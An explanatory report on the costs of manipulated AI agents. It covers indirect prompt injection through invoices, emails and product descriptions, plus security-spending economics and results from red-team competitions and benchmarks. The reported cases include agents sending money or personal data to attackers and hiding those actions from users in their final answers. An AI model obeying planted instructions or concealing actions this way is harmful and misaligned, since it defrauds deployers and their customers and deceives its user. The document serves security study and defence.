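# Financial harm from manipulated AI agents: what attacks cost companies and how the losses affect security and deployment

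## How a manipulated agent differs from a misbehaving chatbot

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model that carries out tasks using ordinary software functions, such as making a payment, issuing a refund, opening a file or sending an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay invoices, book travel and write code. This exposes them to a kind of fraud that older software did not allow, in which an outsider who can get text in front of an agent can sometimes get it to act on the company's money, prices or files for the outsider's benefit. The practical questions are how much these attacks cost, who pays, and whether the risk of paying makes companies more careful.

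### Agents and the text they read

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working description close to common usage, in which an agent is a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for its user.

In an AI agent, the model only takes in and produces text. A program called the harness gives it a task and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the details, such as an amount and an account number, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. A plain chatbot can use the same model, but it has no tools, so it only displays the output on a screen.

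The weakness is that the model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every email or web page the agent opens as one growing stream of text. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2026 by Bruce Schneier and three co-authors, explains that language models, unlike conventional software, have no boundary between commands and data. An instruction hidden in a harmless-looking document can therefore carry the same weight as one from the operator.

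Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text from an outsider that an AI system follows as if it came from its operator. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs hostile input as a command. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In an indirect one, which the researcher Kai Greshake introduced in 2023, the attacker plants it in material that the agent will read while working for somebody else. The distinction matters for tracing a loss, because a direct attacker is a customer or visitor, often with an account and a name, while an indirect attacker can be a stranger to everyone involved. In an indirect attack, the user is also among the victims. The distinction may not matter much for designing defences, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner,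 Buesser and colleagues, 2025) drops it.

A jailbreak is a user's own prompt that gets a model to produce content its lab has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. People use the term inconsistently. Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, admitted in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had long thought jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection, until an online exchange with Willison, Greshake and others changed his mind. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection, because they see a model that produces a napalm recipe as its vendor's embarrassment rather than their own problem.

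People can also manipulate an agent without injecting instructions. An agent with authority to grant refunds may pay a customer who lies about a broken lamp, and one that negotiates may give in to a stubborn haggler. These tactics also work on human shop assistants. A filter that looks for hostile commands would miss them because the conversation contains none.

### Who is involved

The lab develops the underlying model. The deployer uses an agent in its own business or product. The user gives the agent its tasks, and may be the deployer's employee or a customer on its website. The attacker wants something the agent can reach. Third parties include the people whose records are in the files, the supplier waiting for payment, and the bank that moves the money.

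One party can hold two roles. A customer who talks a shop's agent into an undeserved refund is both user and attacker, and Google is both lab and deployer when it puts its own model into Gmail. The Frontier Model Forum says developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users share responsibility for agent security. But the party best able to prevent a loss may not be the one that bears it.

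### Three routes from an attack to a loss

A manipulated agent can send money to the wrong place. Suppose a furniture importer has an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. An attacker slips in a doctored invoice, and the agent pays €18,000 into the attacker's account. The company loses the cash immediately. Unless a bank stops the transfer, the real supplier will probably be the first to notice, some weeks later, when the bill is overdue. The employee who set the task may see nothing odd, because users tend to look only at an agent's final response and an attack can leave no sign in that response. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a study of a large public attack competition, treats this danger as neglected.

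An attacker could also use the importer's agent to defraud others. If the agent sends false payment requests to the importer's customers from the importer's real address, the customers who pay lose the money, and they or their banks find out first. The importer's accounts show no sign of the fraud until complaints and claims arrive.

Losses from a bad price are harder to see. Suppose a hotel lets an agent quote group rates. A customer invents a rival offer, the agent lowers the room rate from €140 to €60 a night, and the customer books 40 rooms for two nights. The hotel receives €6,400 less than it would have at the full rate, but no money has left it, and the actual loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the hotel would have filled the rooms at the full rate, it lost about €6,400. If the rooms would have stood empty, and servicing one costs €45 a night, the hotel made €1,200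 from the booking. An unearned refund is simpler to count, since cash goes out and the goods may never come back. A bad discount looks much like a sensible one, so it may go unnoticed until someone reviews margins at the end of the month, if anyone does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar case, in which a buyer tries to get a large discount on a new car by using prompt injection on a sales chatbot.

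Data theft leaves the least trace. For example, an insurance broker might use an agent to read an inbox, look up client files and send replies. Hidden instructions in a stranger's email could make the agent send a batch of medical records to the attacker. The attacker gets a copy, so the broker still has every file and has no direct loss, meaning money or goods gone before anyone starts to investigate. It later pays for lawyers, notices to clients and claims, and it loses business. The broker may well learn of the theft from someone outside the company, such as a client who gets a suspiciously well-informed phone call, a security researcher, or the thief asking for money.

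These routes do not all need the same kind of agent. According to Willison, data theft requires a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. The hotel's agent could lose money without access to private data, because it only has to read a stranger's messages and have the authority to set a price.

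Meta tried to cover such cases in October 2025 with its "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can together do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security. On that reading, the hotel's booking system probably counts, so the agent has all three properties and a person should approve its quotes. Requiring that approval would remove much of the reason for using the agent.

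### Embarrassment and money

Schulhoff drew a sharp contrast between chatbots and agents in a blog post and a podcast interview in late 2025. He knows the attacks well, having collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts through HackAPrompt. He has a commercial interest because he sells courses and security testing, although much of his advice is to buy less.

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff tells companies they don't need to worry about this kind of problem if their chatbot isn't connected to databases or tools. Someone may trick it into producing hate speech, but that person could get the same text from ChatGPT. In an interview for Lenny's Podcast, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, he adds that anyone can fake such an exchange by editing a web page in the browser. He says the only remaining damage is to the company's reputation, and that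 no filter will reliably prevent it. He is only slightly more concerned about systems whose actions can affect no one but the user.

Agents that read material from strangers and can act on it are different. His example is an email assistant whose user asks it to forward the day's operational messages to a chief of staff. One incoming message contains an injection that makes the assistant send mail to an attacker as well. It might still forward the right messages to the chief of staff, so nothing looks wrong. In the interview he says that badly secured agents could leak users' data and cost the company or its users money. In the post he expects people to "get hurt/lose money/data" as capable agents spread.

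A chatbot without tools can still cost a company money if it tells a customer a price or refund policy that the company then has to honour. Reputational harm also costs money, though the amount is hard to estimate.

Still, if Schulhoff is right that a manipulated agent costs a company money while a misbehaving chatbot only embarrasses it, it seems to follow that companies will have a stronger reason to invest in securing agents than they ever had with chatbots. Schulhoff does not draw this conclusion. His nearest remark comes in the interview, when he explains why he expects a correction in the market for guardrails (separate filters, usually AI models themselves, that try to block harmful inputs or outputs). He says companies do not often deploy agents that can do damage, and would really care about security only when they did. This addresses when a company has reason to care but leaves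 open whether losses will make anyone spend. His interviewer, Lenny Rachitsky, gets closer when he supposes that the problem will become a bigger priority once things start to break. Schulhoff responds with his forecast for the guardrail vendors.

WitnessAI's *Trust Is No Longer Enough* forecasts without qualification that high-profile attacks will free up security budgets, bring in more buyers and make deals close three times faster. WitnessAI sells AI security, so it would gain from all of this. The forecast also attributes these changes to publicity, which is closer to embarrassment than to a recorded financial loss. None of these people makes the full argument that the losses themselves lead to more spending, which is an inference from what they say.

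Schulhoff writes that labs are "investing in capabilities over security at the moment", and he thinks this makes sense because security becomes a problem only when models are capable. In the interview, he adds a commercial reason, which is that a smarter model earns more money while a very secure but stupid one is worthless. If labs are only waiting for models to become capable, security spending should catch up once agents are good enough to be dangerous. By June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was describing the best agents as able to plan and execute long sequences of actions reliably, so labs can no longer easily justify the delay by pointing to weak models. If the cause is instead constant competition between labs, better agents will not change their priorities.

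Schulhoff wrote that "in 99% of cases" attacks of this sort would not be a concern, because the company was running a question-answering bot, a search tool with proper access controls, or a coding agent in a sealed-off environment with no outside data. The 99% figure is not based on a survey and is best read as "nearly all". He also said that no very damaging attack had yet happened, which the page for Lenny's Podcast attributes to luck and to agents not yet being capable enough to do real damage. Both observations describe the end of 2025 and would stop being true as companies gave agents more to do.

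It is also unclear how much protection more spending would buy. Schulhoff argues that guardrails do not work and that nobody can patch a model the way an engineer patches a bug. Vendors would dispute the claim about guardrails, but the labs do not claim to have a cure. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement that Willison reproduces. Agents are also harder to defend than chatbots, whatever the budget. Developers can train a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but training it to send emails except when a request seems suspicious requires a distinction that is difficult even to describe.

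Schulhoff instead recommends tight permissions, isolated environments for running code, and someone on staff who understands both AI and conventional security. If those measures aren't enough, he suggests that a company might not deploy the agent at all. Fear of losses could therefore lead companies to give agents less authority or to hold back products, and security spending figures would not reflect either effect.

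## Economic theory: who bears the loss and who invests in security

A company deciding how much to spend on protecting an agent, or whether to run one at all, has to put a price on attacks that have not happened yet. Economists use the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost over many years or many similar companies. For a manipulated agent it has two parts, since small thefts may be frequent and large losses rare:

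expected yearly loss = (attempts × success rate × loss per success) + (yearly chance of a large loss × its size)

In an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 200,000 refund requests a year and saves $3 on each, or $600,000 in total. Fraudsters attack it 1,000 times a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the retailer $400, for an annual loss of $20,000. There is also a 2% chance each year that someone gets the agent to leak customer records, which would cost $5 million. That risk adds $100,000, bringing the expected annual loss to $120,000.

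In most years the retailer would lose about $20,000 and might conclude that the agent was safe. Most of the expected loss comes from an event that would happen about once in 50 years, so the retailer can't learn its likelihood from experience. The savings are still five times the expected loss, so the agent is worth running with no further protection. If nothing else changed, fraudsters would have to make 25,000 attempts a year, one for every eight requests, before losses cancelled out the savings.

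Attackers' success rate also depends on how long they keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. A company that estimates the success rate from a short test will probably underestimate its losses.

### How much protection is worth buying

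The standard model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm owns something worth protecting, such as a customer list. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise

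[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The net benefit of security spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost of achieving it. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, and for two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they prove that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. It is often much less.

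A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same small fraction k of the remaining risk. If the expected loss starts at A, spending z reduces it to A × e^(−kz), and the firm chooses z to minimize the remaining loss plus z. Provided kA is greater than 1, the best z is ln(kA)/k. As a share of A, this is ln(kA)/(kA), which peaks at 1/e when kA equals e. The best level of spending is highest when defences are moderately effective, because money spent on weak defences is mostly wasted and very effective defences need little money.

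For the refund agent, the ceiling is $120,000/e, or about $44,000. If every $30,000 of spending halves the remaining risk, the best amount to spend happens to be almost exactly that ceiling. Spending that much leaves an expected loss of about $43,000, which the retailer would be right to accept.

The Gordon-Loeb model's assumptions only partly fit AI agents. The model covers one period and one threat, and it assumes the firm cannot influence how often it is attacked. It interprets spending as an addition to existing protection, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) keeps that interpretation when it extends the model to attacks that arrive in bursts. The model also assumes no new fixed costs. A retailer that must first hire someone who understands AI security might reasonably spend more than 37% of its expected loss, or decide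 that the investment isn't worth it.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm cares only about average losses, and they leave out catastrophic losses for that reason. A $5 million leak might give a large retailer a bad quarter but bankrupt a small one, and fear of ruin would push the small retailer to spend more than the rule allows. But a company with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to spend on preventing the rest of the damage, which falls on its customers and creditors.

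The 37% limit has exceptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Jan Willemson built examples within the original assumptions in which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition about smoothness takes it close to 100%. If the refund agent's risk fell in an almost straight line, reaching zero at $110,000 of spending, nearly every dollar would prevent slightly more than a dollar of loss, and the retailer should spend almost the whole sum. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved that the limit holds whenever S is "log-convex", meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Better filters may well meet this condition, but taking away an agent's ability to send email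 does not, because it closes a route completely.

High vulnerability alone does not justify spending on security. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, investment pays only when an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that range, a dollar spent on protection reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar. If Schulhoff is right that guardrails don't work, a well-informed company would have no reason to buy more guardrails even if its losses from agents grew.

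Other defences seem to work better. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained an open model against strong injections. Attackers allowed 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier defended model. A retailer that rents a closed model from a lab cannot retrain it this way, but the lab can. Whether the lab does so depends partly on what it stands to lose.

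### When someone else pays

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Suppose the retailer bears only 40% of the expected loss. It pays for all $20,000 of refund fraud but only $28,000 of the $100,000 expected from a leak, because most of the harm from a leak falls on customers and their banks. The ceiling on its security spending falls to about $17,700, and the amount it would choose to spend can fall much further. In the table, each $30,000 of security spending is still assumed to halve the remaining risk.

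| | Retailer bears all of the loss | Retailer bears 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's expected loss before new spending | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| Gordon–Loeb ceiling | $44,000 | $17,700 |
| Retailer's best spending | $44,000 | $4,500 |
| Expected loss left, counting everyone | $43,000 | $108,000 |

The retailer cuts its security spending by about 90%, and the total damage more than doubles. If its share of the loss fell below about 36%, it would spend nothing. A retailer that bore the whole loss would use an agent only if it saved at least 60 cents a request, before any security spending, but at a 40% share, 24 cents is enough. An agent that saved 40 cents a request would therefore make money for the retailer even though it cost everyone together more than it saved.

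*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) recounts how Gordon and colleagues later extended the Gordon–Loeb model to find the best level of security spending for society, by adding the cost to outsiders to the firm's private loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that deploy AI, and argues that the share of harm they bear falls towards zero when enforcement is weak or the harm is diffuse and delayed. The harm from data theft is often both diffuse and delayed. Moore's *Security Economics* (2024) uses the example of the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. Equifax was responsible for guarding the data, but much of the harm fell on those people, other institutions and the US government.

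Fraud against third parties raises the same problem. Ross Anderson observes in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that computer users who would happily pay $100 to protect themselves are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop their machines being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The furniture importer whose agent sends false payment requests to its customers has similarly little reason to pay for prevention, at least until those customers demand their money back.

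Liability can shift losses to a party able to prevent them. Economists usually recommend placing it on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which, as Moore points out, may not be the party at fault. For agents there may be no single such party. If 1,000 retailers ran the same refund agent, the lab might be able to halve their losses for $5 million, preventing $60 million of losses a year. Each retailer would gain at most $60,000 a year from the work and would prefer the others to pay for it. But the lab is badly placed to decide that a particular retailer's agent should refund no more than $50 or have no access to customer records, while the retailer can impose both limits cheaply.

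*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party not exposed to the loss will tend to invest too little in reducing it. It describes a case in which a human supervisor is exposed because they approved an agent's last step, while the designer of the memory layer that caused the error is not.

Liability alone might not make an AI provider invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other companies. Making the provider liable raises safety investment directly but can also lower it indirectly, and the net effect depends on the nature of the accident costs. In one case, investment and profits stay the same and the provider just charges higher access fees.

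### Cash machines and tolerated fraud

Anderson's best-known example of liability changing behaviour is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less. Their rule invited false claims, but these cost the average American bank only an estimated $15,000 a year.

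Anderson's later essay *The Threat* states the general lesson that security tends to fail when one party protects a system and another suffers the losses. The cash-machine evidence comes from a decades-old comparison of four countries whose banks surely differed in other ways. Still, the difference is in the direction the theory predicts, and Moore describes a plausible mechanism: British banks could dismiss a complaint by saying that the customer must have been careless with the PIN.

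Exposure to losses does not always lead companies to spend more on security. The American banks spent less than the European ones but used the money more effectively, so the more careless banks had the larger security budgets. If losses from manipulated agents make companies more careful, the result may be fewer successful attacks without larger budgets.

Full liability can give a company the right incentives and still leave it with regular losses from fraud. American banks usually refund disputed card payments without asking questions, and they continue to issue cards. They could stop more fraud by declining more payments, but they would also turn away honest customers and lose the income from them. Beyond some point, accepting fraud is cheaper than preventing it. For the same reason, the retailer in the example accepts $43,000 of expected losses even when it bears all of them.

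This works for losses that a company can measure and repay. A bank can refund a stolen $200, but an insurance broker can't make leaked medical records private again.

### Why the market may not supply good security

A company buying a security product for its agent can't easily tell a good filter from a poor one, and vendors dislike independent testing, so buyers go by price and by features they can see. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. In Moore's version, a town has ten good cars worth $2,000 each and ten bad ones worth $1,000 each, all of which look alike. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't verify, and owners of good cars won't sell them at a low price, so only the bad cars sell, at $1,000.

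Managers' own interests make this worse. Anderson writes that they often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because that choice is least likely to get them fired if something goes wrong. Official evaluations didn't solve the problem in the cases Anderson worked on, because vendors paid for them and could look for the most lenient evaluator. So fear of losses could increase sales of guardrails without making agents much safer.

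Labs have a different reason to neglect security. When a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first company to enter the market can win most of it. Anderson considers it rational in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Moore recounts that Microsoft invested heavily in Windows security only after Windows had become dominant, and then delivered the next version late and over budget. This supports the less hopeful explanation for why labs put capabilities ahead of security, that they are competing rather than simply waiting for agents to become dangerous. The comparison is limited because a deployer can probably change its AI model more easily than an office could abandon Windows. A deployer that had lost money could demand better security by threatening to switch, if it could tell which lab offered it.

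### What attackers earn

The Gordon–Loeb model assumes a fixed number of attacks, but thieves make more attempts when the profit is higher. In the refund example, an attempt brings in $20 on average, which is 5% of $400. If each attempt costs the thief $1 in time and computing, the average profit is $19, so the thief has a strong incentive to make more than 1,000 attempts. Halving the success rate still leaves a profit of $9. The profit disappears only if the success rate falls to 0.25% or the retailer limits refunds to $20. A modest improvement in security therefore reduces the average loss per attempt without deterring thieves, but a large improvement or a tight limit on the agent's authority could end the attacks.

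Embarrassing a company rarely brings in this kind of income. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) lists curiosity and ideology among the motives for early internet attacks, including the 1996 defacement that turned the Department of Justice's website into the "Department of Injustice". Someone who gets a shop's chatbot to swear probably wants amusement or attention. Repeating the prank adds little once the screenshot has spread, whereas a refund trick can bring in the same amount each time it works. Exceptions include extortionists who threaten to publish something embarrassing and activists who keep up a campaign.

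Repetition should give companies a stronger reason to act against theft, provided they notice it. An attempt to embarrass a company succeeds only if people hear about it, so its managers usually hear about it too, but a thief wants the theft to go unnoticed.

Fraud also becomes more organised when it is profitable. In an article on payment fraud, Anderson describes how gangs once did the whole job themselves, from writing malicious code to selling the goods they bought with fake cards, which kept fraud fairly small and simple. From about 2004, they began to specialise. If stealing through AI agents proves profitable, criminals seem likely to divide the work in a similar way.

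Carlini and colleagues put the attacker's calculation in a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

When an attack is expensive to develop, it makes sense for criminals either to put a lot of work into one rich target, such as a bank, or to use one crude method on millions of people. A small company is not rich enough for the first approach and too unusual for the second. Language models can make it worth attacking because they cheaply adapt an attack to each victim. Criminals can also use unreliable models, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value, while a company whose refund agent made mistakes at that rate would be in serious trouble.

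Carlini and colleagues ran their experiments in spring 2025, when some of these attacks worked but weren't yet profitable. A model searched 200 little-used browser extensions for $270 and found three serious flaws. The average reward for reporting a comparable flaw at a company with millions of users was $501, so the researchers doubted that anyone could make money from obscure extensions. In another test, a model working inside a customer's banking session made a $500 transfer for about $3 in computing, although the bank's confirmation step would have stopped a real thief. The paper's argument depends on falling prices. One model found passwords in old emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, at less than a hundredth of the price.

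These experiments used AI to attack ordinary software and people's accounts, but the formula applies equally to attacks on agents. If many companies build agents on the same model, an attacker may be able to develop one injection and try it on all of them, including the furniture importer that was once too small to bother with.

The damage can also be far greater than the attacker's gain. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a false news item that costs less than a cent to write leads each trading agent that reads it to place about $16,000 of orders. The attacker could earn roughly $10 per agent by trading ahead of those orders, but only with capital and access to a broker. The small profit and these requirements should deter a petty thief, but not someone who simply wants to disrupt the market.

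### What the theory predicts and where it needs data

On this reasoning, deployers would protect their own cash before other people's data. They would tolerate a steady level of small thefts and keep profitable agents running, while limiting what those agents can do wherever that is cheap. Attackers would repeat profitable attacks and move on to smaller companies as the cost of attacking falls.

A manipulated agent does not necessarily give a company a stronger reason to invest in security than an embarrassing chatbot does. A dollar of sales lost to a bad reputation counts the same in the Gordon–Loeb model as a stolen dollar, and the worked example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* includes reputational damage in the loss. A chatbot with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 million scandal has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, the same as the retailer's possible leak. Agents create a stronger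 incentive only if the companies deploying them bear larger losses, or if managers take those losses more seriously because they are easier to count.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that companies don't have. If the yearly chance of a leak were 0.5% instead of 2%, the refund agent's expected loss would be $45,000 and the spending ceiling about $16,600. At 5%, they would be $270,000 and about $99,000. Companies avoid disclosing attacks and seldom discuss what they cost, so a retailer has little evidence for choosing between these estimates.

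Moore points out that Gordon and Loeb chose their functions for mathematical convenience and did not design the model to set a particular company's budget. Security chiefs mostly work from checklists of recommended controls instead. One study that accounted for industry and the timing of investments found that firms with more protective measures had fewer incidents. But how much security spending reduces financial losses remains largely unknown, even for conventional systems. For agents, experiments can measure how often attacks succeed, but data on the number of real attempts, the cost of a leak and the deployer's share of that cost have to come from companies' experience.

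## Experiments on stolen money and leaked data

Researchers measure how often attacks succeed by giving an agent simulated tools, such as a bank account with invented money, and letting people or other AI systems attack it. They may report the attack success rate as the share of messages that work, the share of conversations in which an attack works, or the share of tasks that attackers eventually break. The rate for the same agent can therefore be very low or very high depending on the measure.

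### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing and guardrails, ran the largest early test in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several labs as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a forbidden outcome, such as showing one patient's medical records to another patient. An AI judge decided whether each attack had worked, and human experts reviewed appeals.

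The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a rate of roughly 3.4%. The study's headline success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. Andy Zou, one of the organisers, used a third count in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), and put the rate at one violation in every 25 chats.

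Indirect injections worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, the category closest to stolen money, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. A company like the furniture importer is exposed to the more successful kind of attack because its agent reads invoices from strangers. Checking the identity of everyone who talks to the agent would not help much, because indirect attackers don't talk to it.

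Participants got every model to produce every forbidden behaviour at least once. The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that participants had not attacked. A single query was enough to produce between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and most agents had failed on nearly all of them after 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

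Gray Swan's second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, added a concealment requirement that matters for fraud. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to its user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the day's summary, so the user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

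The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called business tools, for example in shopping or finance (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

These rates exclude attacks that worked but left a trace the user could see. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Even when the user notices a payment, the money has already been sent, although a quick call to the bank may recover it.

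Unlike most real attackers, the participants saw the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew exactly which action they were trying to cause, and could watch the agent respond. The study therefore treats its rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. It did not test attackers who adapt over several turns, and most of the models ran with reasoning mode off.

### Passwords and personal data in a simulated bank

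AgentDojo, a widely used test environment from 2024, gives agents 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks and plants text meant to divert them. Its simulated bank has 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as making a transfer or summarising a statement. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's specific goal, and separately records whether the agent finished the user's task.

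In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used this bank to study whether an agent would leak information it saw while working. A planted message asked the agent to email some of the user's details to an outsider. The researchers tried four versions of the request, with and without the password, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They counted an attack as successful if any sensitive detail leaked.

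Most models complied about 20% of the time, and Llama 4 about 40%. When the message asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 always refused. When it asked only for other details, such as the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases. Models leaked more when the message asked for the password and one other detail, but they usually leaked the other detail. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 leaked the password, GPT-3.5 in three of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%). When the message asked for the password and two other details, most models leaked the password at least occasionally.

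This is probably because safety training had taught the models that passwords are secret, but not that a home address can be. In one respect, a leaked address is worse for a bank customer, because it is much harder to change than a password. A caller who knows someone's balance and address can also impersonate the bank fairly convincingly.

These models are old and the attacks were simple, but the results on defences should stay relevant for longer. On the original 16 tasks, some of AgentDojo's built-in defences cut GPT-4o's leaks to zero. When the researchers extended the test to 48 tasks, the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average, and none of those defences stopped every leak. Most of them also made the agent worse at its job, so a bank using them would get fewer tasks finished.

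### A valid payment for the wrong shoes

Payment systems can require the customer's signature to guard against an agent that misspends money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with three signed records called mandates. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a working version of AP2 for purchases made with the customer present, and attacked it.

The customer describes what they want, and a shopping agent turns the description into an Intent Mandate, which the customer approves. The shopping agent then asks the merchant's agent for suitable products and ranks them. Once the customer chooses one, a credentials agent supplies the delivery and payment details, and the merchant's agent works out the final price. These go into a Cart Mandate, which the customer reviews and approves. Finally, the customer signs a Payment Mandate, and a payment processor checks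 the signature before moving the money. If anyone alters a mandate after approval, the signature check fails.

The weak point is the ranking, which happens before there is a cart to sign. Debi and colleagues gave the system one task, finding basketball shoes for outdoor use, and played a dishonest merchant who could edit a product description but had no access to signatures or payment details. The attack succeeded if the merchant's product ranked first. That never happened in ten ordinary trials, but it happened in all ten trials with an injection in the description, and in six of those the result clearly conflicted with the customer's requirements. Every mandate was still formally valid, because the signature proves only that the customer approved the cart, not that the shopping agent compared the shoes fairly.

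In a second attack, a dishonest customer tried to obtain other people's stored details through ordinary conversation. The system exposed another user's data in two of ten trials and partially attempted to retrieve it in three more. With so few trials, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The experiment also used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and measured rankings instead of completed purchases. A customer who looked at the cart might well notice the wrong brand.

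As with the hotel's bad discount, the size of the loss would depend on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the customer pays $120 for shoes that are worth $80 to them. They have lost $40, the dishonest merchant has gained a sale, and an honest competitor has lost one without finding out. How often this could happen depends on adoption. Early in 2026, *SoK*, a survey of agent payment systems by Mao, Wang and colleagues, described AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation.

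### When the agent asks a question

Developers want agents to ask about unclear instructions, as a careful employee would. *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Scale, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, found that asking can make an agent easier to attack.

The test builds on AgentDojo and has 728 combinations of a task and an attack. The researchers ran each one twice, first with complete instructions and then with a detail missing, so that the agent had to ask for it. In the second version, the attacker's text arrived with the answer. This could happen if the importer's agent asked which bank account a supplier uses and an honest employee pasted in a paragraph from the doctored invoice.

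Most leading closed models resisted almost all attacks when they had complete instructions but became vulnerable when they asked a question, with attacks on several models succeeding more than ten times as often. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that resisted attacks in both cases, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 became somewhat more vulnerable after asking. Attacks on DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, succeeded 65% of the time when it had complete instructions.

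Scale also tried two inexpensive defences. A filter for suspicious content reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.3% to 12.3%, and limiting the available tools reduced it to 19.3%. For Gemini 3 Flash, which started at 35.7%, limiting tools worked better, reducing the rate to 23.9%, compared with 27.0% for the filter. Filtering is difficult because the same message may contain both the answer the agent needs and the instruction it should ignore. Siegel worries most about cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and also carries out the attacker's. A company that checks only whether the user's task was done will miss these attacks.

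### Agents with working email accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) took a less controlled approach. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 their own email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and access to the Discord chat service. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper reports no success rate, because its aim was to show that particular failures could happen. Some attempts failed, including a request for help with forging email.

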